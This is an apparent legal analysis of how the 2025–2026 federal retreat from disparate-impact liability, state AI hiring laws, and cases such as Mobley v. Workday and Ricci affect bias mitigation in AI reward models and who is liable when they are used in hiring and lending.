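Charlotte Burrows chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, from 2021 to 2025. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) replies that the law forbids only unjustified impact and protects people of every race. She argues that an employer whose test measures the ability to do the job doesn't need quotas. She also rejects the Office's reliance on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court ruling about drawing voting districts by race, because hiring law doesn't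 require anyone to sort people by race.

*Griggs* is the biggest problem for the narrow reading, since the Court imposed liability even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that there was at least a serious risk of such intent, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced the test on the day Title VII took effect. This is a fair point about the company, but the Court said Congress had aimed the law at consequences as well as motives. But the Court also warned in *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, that liability for statistical gaps alone would raise serious constitutional questions. The current Court might accept some of the Office's limits but not all of them.

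### What federal agencies have given up

The opinion followed Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025. The order aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

Agencies then began to repeal their disparate impact rules. The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that its civil rights regulations would cover only intentional discrimination, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July with a rule that took effect immediately, without public comment, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*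 (2026) describes a similar final rule from the Health Department. The Federal Trade Commission has also cut back on disparate impact, according to Appel's *FTC pares back disparate impact* (2026).

The EEOC has stopped investigating disparate impact complaints, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. By October 2026 it had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. The same month, it rescinded its 2012 guidance on how employers should treat criminal records, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026).

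The commission may also stop collecting some of the data that would reveal a gap. In July it voted 2–1 to propose ending the yearly reports in which companies with at least 100 employees give the race and sex of their workforce. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, said the reports may encourage employers to discriminate (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, said that ending them would cripple its ability to protect workers. Because the reports cover whole workforces, an investigator couldn't use them to isolate the effect of one AI tool but could use them to decide which companies to examine.

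### What survives

How much these changes matter depends on the statute.

| Area | Where the disparate impact rule comes from | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Title VII itself | Workers can still sue |
| Home loans | The Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court read it in 2015 | Borrowers can still sue |
| Other loans | Mainly the consumer bureau's regulation | The bureau has removed it, and two organizations have sued |
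| Schools, hospitals and others with federal funding | Agency regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Agencies are repealing it, and individuals couldn't sue under it anyway |

The last row reflects *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), in which the Supreme Court held that only agencies can enforce the disparate impact rules under Title VI. Once the agency's rule is gone, a patient who can't prove intent may therefore have no federal remedy for race discrimination if a hospital's assistant gives worse answers in African American Language.

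In employment, the Office's opinion doesn't have the force of law, and employers can still face liability, as Crowell & Moring note. In SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, the employment lawyer Christopher Patrick makes the same point about private lawsuits. Employers will no doubt repeat the Office's arguments in court, and a later administration could withdraw the opinion.

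The most important private lawsuit about AI is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and got no offers. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025), a federal court in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination in July 2024 but let his disparate impact claims continue. In May 2025 it provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim. That group could include millions of people, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

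Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants claim disparate impact, and HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts agree. The California judge let the claims proceed and in July refused to allow an immediate appeal, according to the timeline in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She had also kept the claims under California law in June. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. The case still shows why disparate impact matters for AI, because the claims that required proof of intent failed at the start.

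State law increasingly fills the gap, and some of it addresses proxies directly. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. An employer there could break the law by using a reward model that ignores every word for race but gives lower scores for certain zip codes. The law does not make clear whether the employer has to know that the zip code is a proxy.

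California's employment regulations have covered automated decision systems since October 2025. They define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one, and they make an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, relevant to a claim. New Jersey adopted rules in December 2025 that set out how disparate impact claims work under state law, including claims about automated tools. In May 2026, by contrast, Colorado dropped a legal duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A bank that operates nationally will probably have to design its assistant for the strictest of these states.

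### Is it legal to train on group labels?

Many methods that make a reward model invariant, or equalize its results, require data on each person's group. This creates a separate legal risk, because deciding by race is disparate treatment even when the purpose is fairness. In *Manhart*, the Court rejected the employer's argument that its rule made men and women equal as groups.

Adding points to one group's scores would be the clearest violation. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex. A bank that added 0.11 to every Black job applicant's margin to close a gap would probably break this rule, if a court counts the assistant's reading of an application as a test.

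An independence penalty uses labels only during training. Whether that is disparate treatment depends largely on how courts read *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam on which white candidates had done better, because it feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost the suit.

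The Office of Legal Counsel reads these cases broadly to mean that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. An independence penalty is meant solely to narrow the difference between racial groups' scores, so on this reading the bank would be discriminating against whichever group's scores fell. Baker makes much the same objection to retraining a model until its results have the right demographics.

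A good counterargument is that training a reward model before anyone applies looks more like designing a test than like throwing out its results. In *Ricci*, New Haven threw out the results of an exam that firefighters had already studied for and taken. The Court said that an employer may still consider, before giving a test, how to design one that is fair to people of every race. The law review article *Race-Aware Algorithms* similarly argues that removing bias from a model is often ordinary nondiscrimination and not a racial preference. The bank's situation would be much closer to New Haven's if it retrained its model after seeing which applicants were about to get interviews, and then ranked the same applicants again.

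The Office's broad reading has other weaknesses. One of the two opinions it cites for the point about neutral actions is a dissent, which Justice Alito wrote in 2024 when the Court declined to hear a challenge to a Virginia high school's race-neutral admissions policy. An appeals court had upheld the policy. The reading is also hard to reconcile with the statute's third step, which penalizes an employer for refusing a less discriminatory alternative. If adopting the alternative to reduce the disparity is itself discrimination, an employer can't safely do what the statute requires.

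*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) strengthens the case against labels, but less directly. The Supreme Court ended the use of race in admissions decisions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The ruling applied the Constitution and Title VI, neither of which governs most hiring by a private bank. The Court also criticized racial categories as arbitrary, in part because it was unclear where Middle Eastern applicants belonged. The same criticism applies to developers who use crude labels. Wang and colleagues, for example, count "middle eastern" as white in their keyword lists.

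The rulings in *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987) let private employers adopt limited affirmative action plans. The Office of Legal Counsel doubts that the rulings would survive today, but the Court hasn't overruled them. EEOC guidelines also offered employers a safe harbor for some race-conscious programs. According to the National Law Review, the Office's opinion removes the legal basis for that protection.

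The legal risk probably depends on what a penalty removes. If raters disliked a dialect that has nothing to do with the job, removing the dialect's effect takes away an advantage that other applicants hadn't earned. But a strong penalty also removes relevant information that differs between groups, such as the length of a credit history. An applicant who loses a place for this reason has a much stronger complaint, because the bank has ignored something in her favor to make the groups' scores match.

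Training on swapped copies of each application is legally safer because it teaches the model to treat people alike without setting targets for groups. Using labels only to audit a finished model also carries less legal risk. Federal regulations generally bar lenders from asking applicants about race or sex, but exceptions include home loans and tests of a lender's own compliance. A bank can therefore collect labels for some audits more easily than for training.

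### Who would be liable?

The obvious defendant under Title VII is the bank that rejected the applicant, because the statute covers employers, employment agencies, unions and training programs. A reward model makes no decision about the applicant and may not be running when she applies.

*Mobley* extends liability to the software vendor. Workday argued that it wasn't Mobley's employer, but the court accepted that it could be an agent of the companies that used its software, and agents fall within the legal definition of an employer, as Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the court found it plausible that these companies had handed over to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The court gave heavy weight to how automated the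 software was and how much decision-making authority it had. California's regulations similarly treat a company as the employer's agent if it carries out a function such as screening on the employer's behalf.

On this reasoning, a company that sells the bank an assistant for sorting job applications could be liable. A company that sells a general-purpose model, which the bank then sets up to screen applicants, is harder to hold liable because it may not know that anyone is using the model to hire. A lab that published a reward model for others to train with is even harder to hold liable, because the bank never delegated anything to the lab and may never have heard of it.

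This can leave a gap in the law of disparate treatment. Suppose the lab's engineers deliberately taught the reward model to penalize zip codes with many Black residents, and the bank bought an assistant trained on that reward without knowing about the penalty. Title VII's ban on disparate treatment might then cover neither of them, because the bank didn't intend to discriminate and the lab isn't an employer or an employer's agent. Unless courts adopt the Office's reading, a disparate impact claim against the bank would avoid this problem, because the claimant wouldn't have to prove intent.

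The bank would then have to defend a reward model it had never seen. It could demand the lab's preference data, rater instructions and any audit results only if its contract gave it that right. The claimant may have even less access. In June 2026, the judge in *Mobley* ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360. If other courts follow that ruling, a company that has its lawyers direct the audit may be able to withhold the results from the people the assistant turned down.
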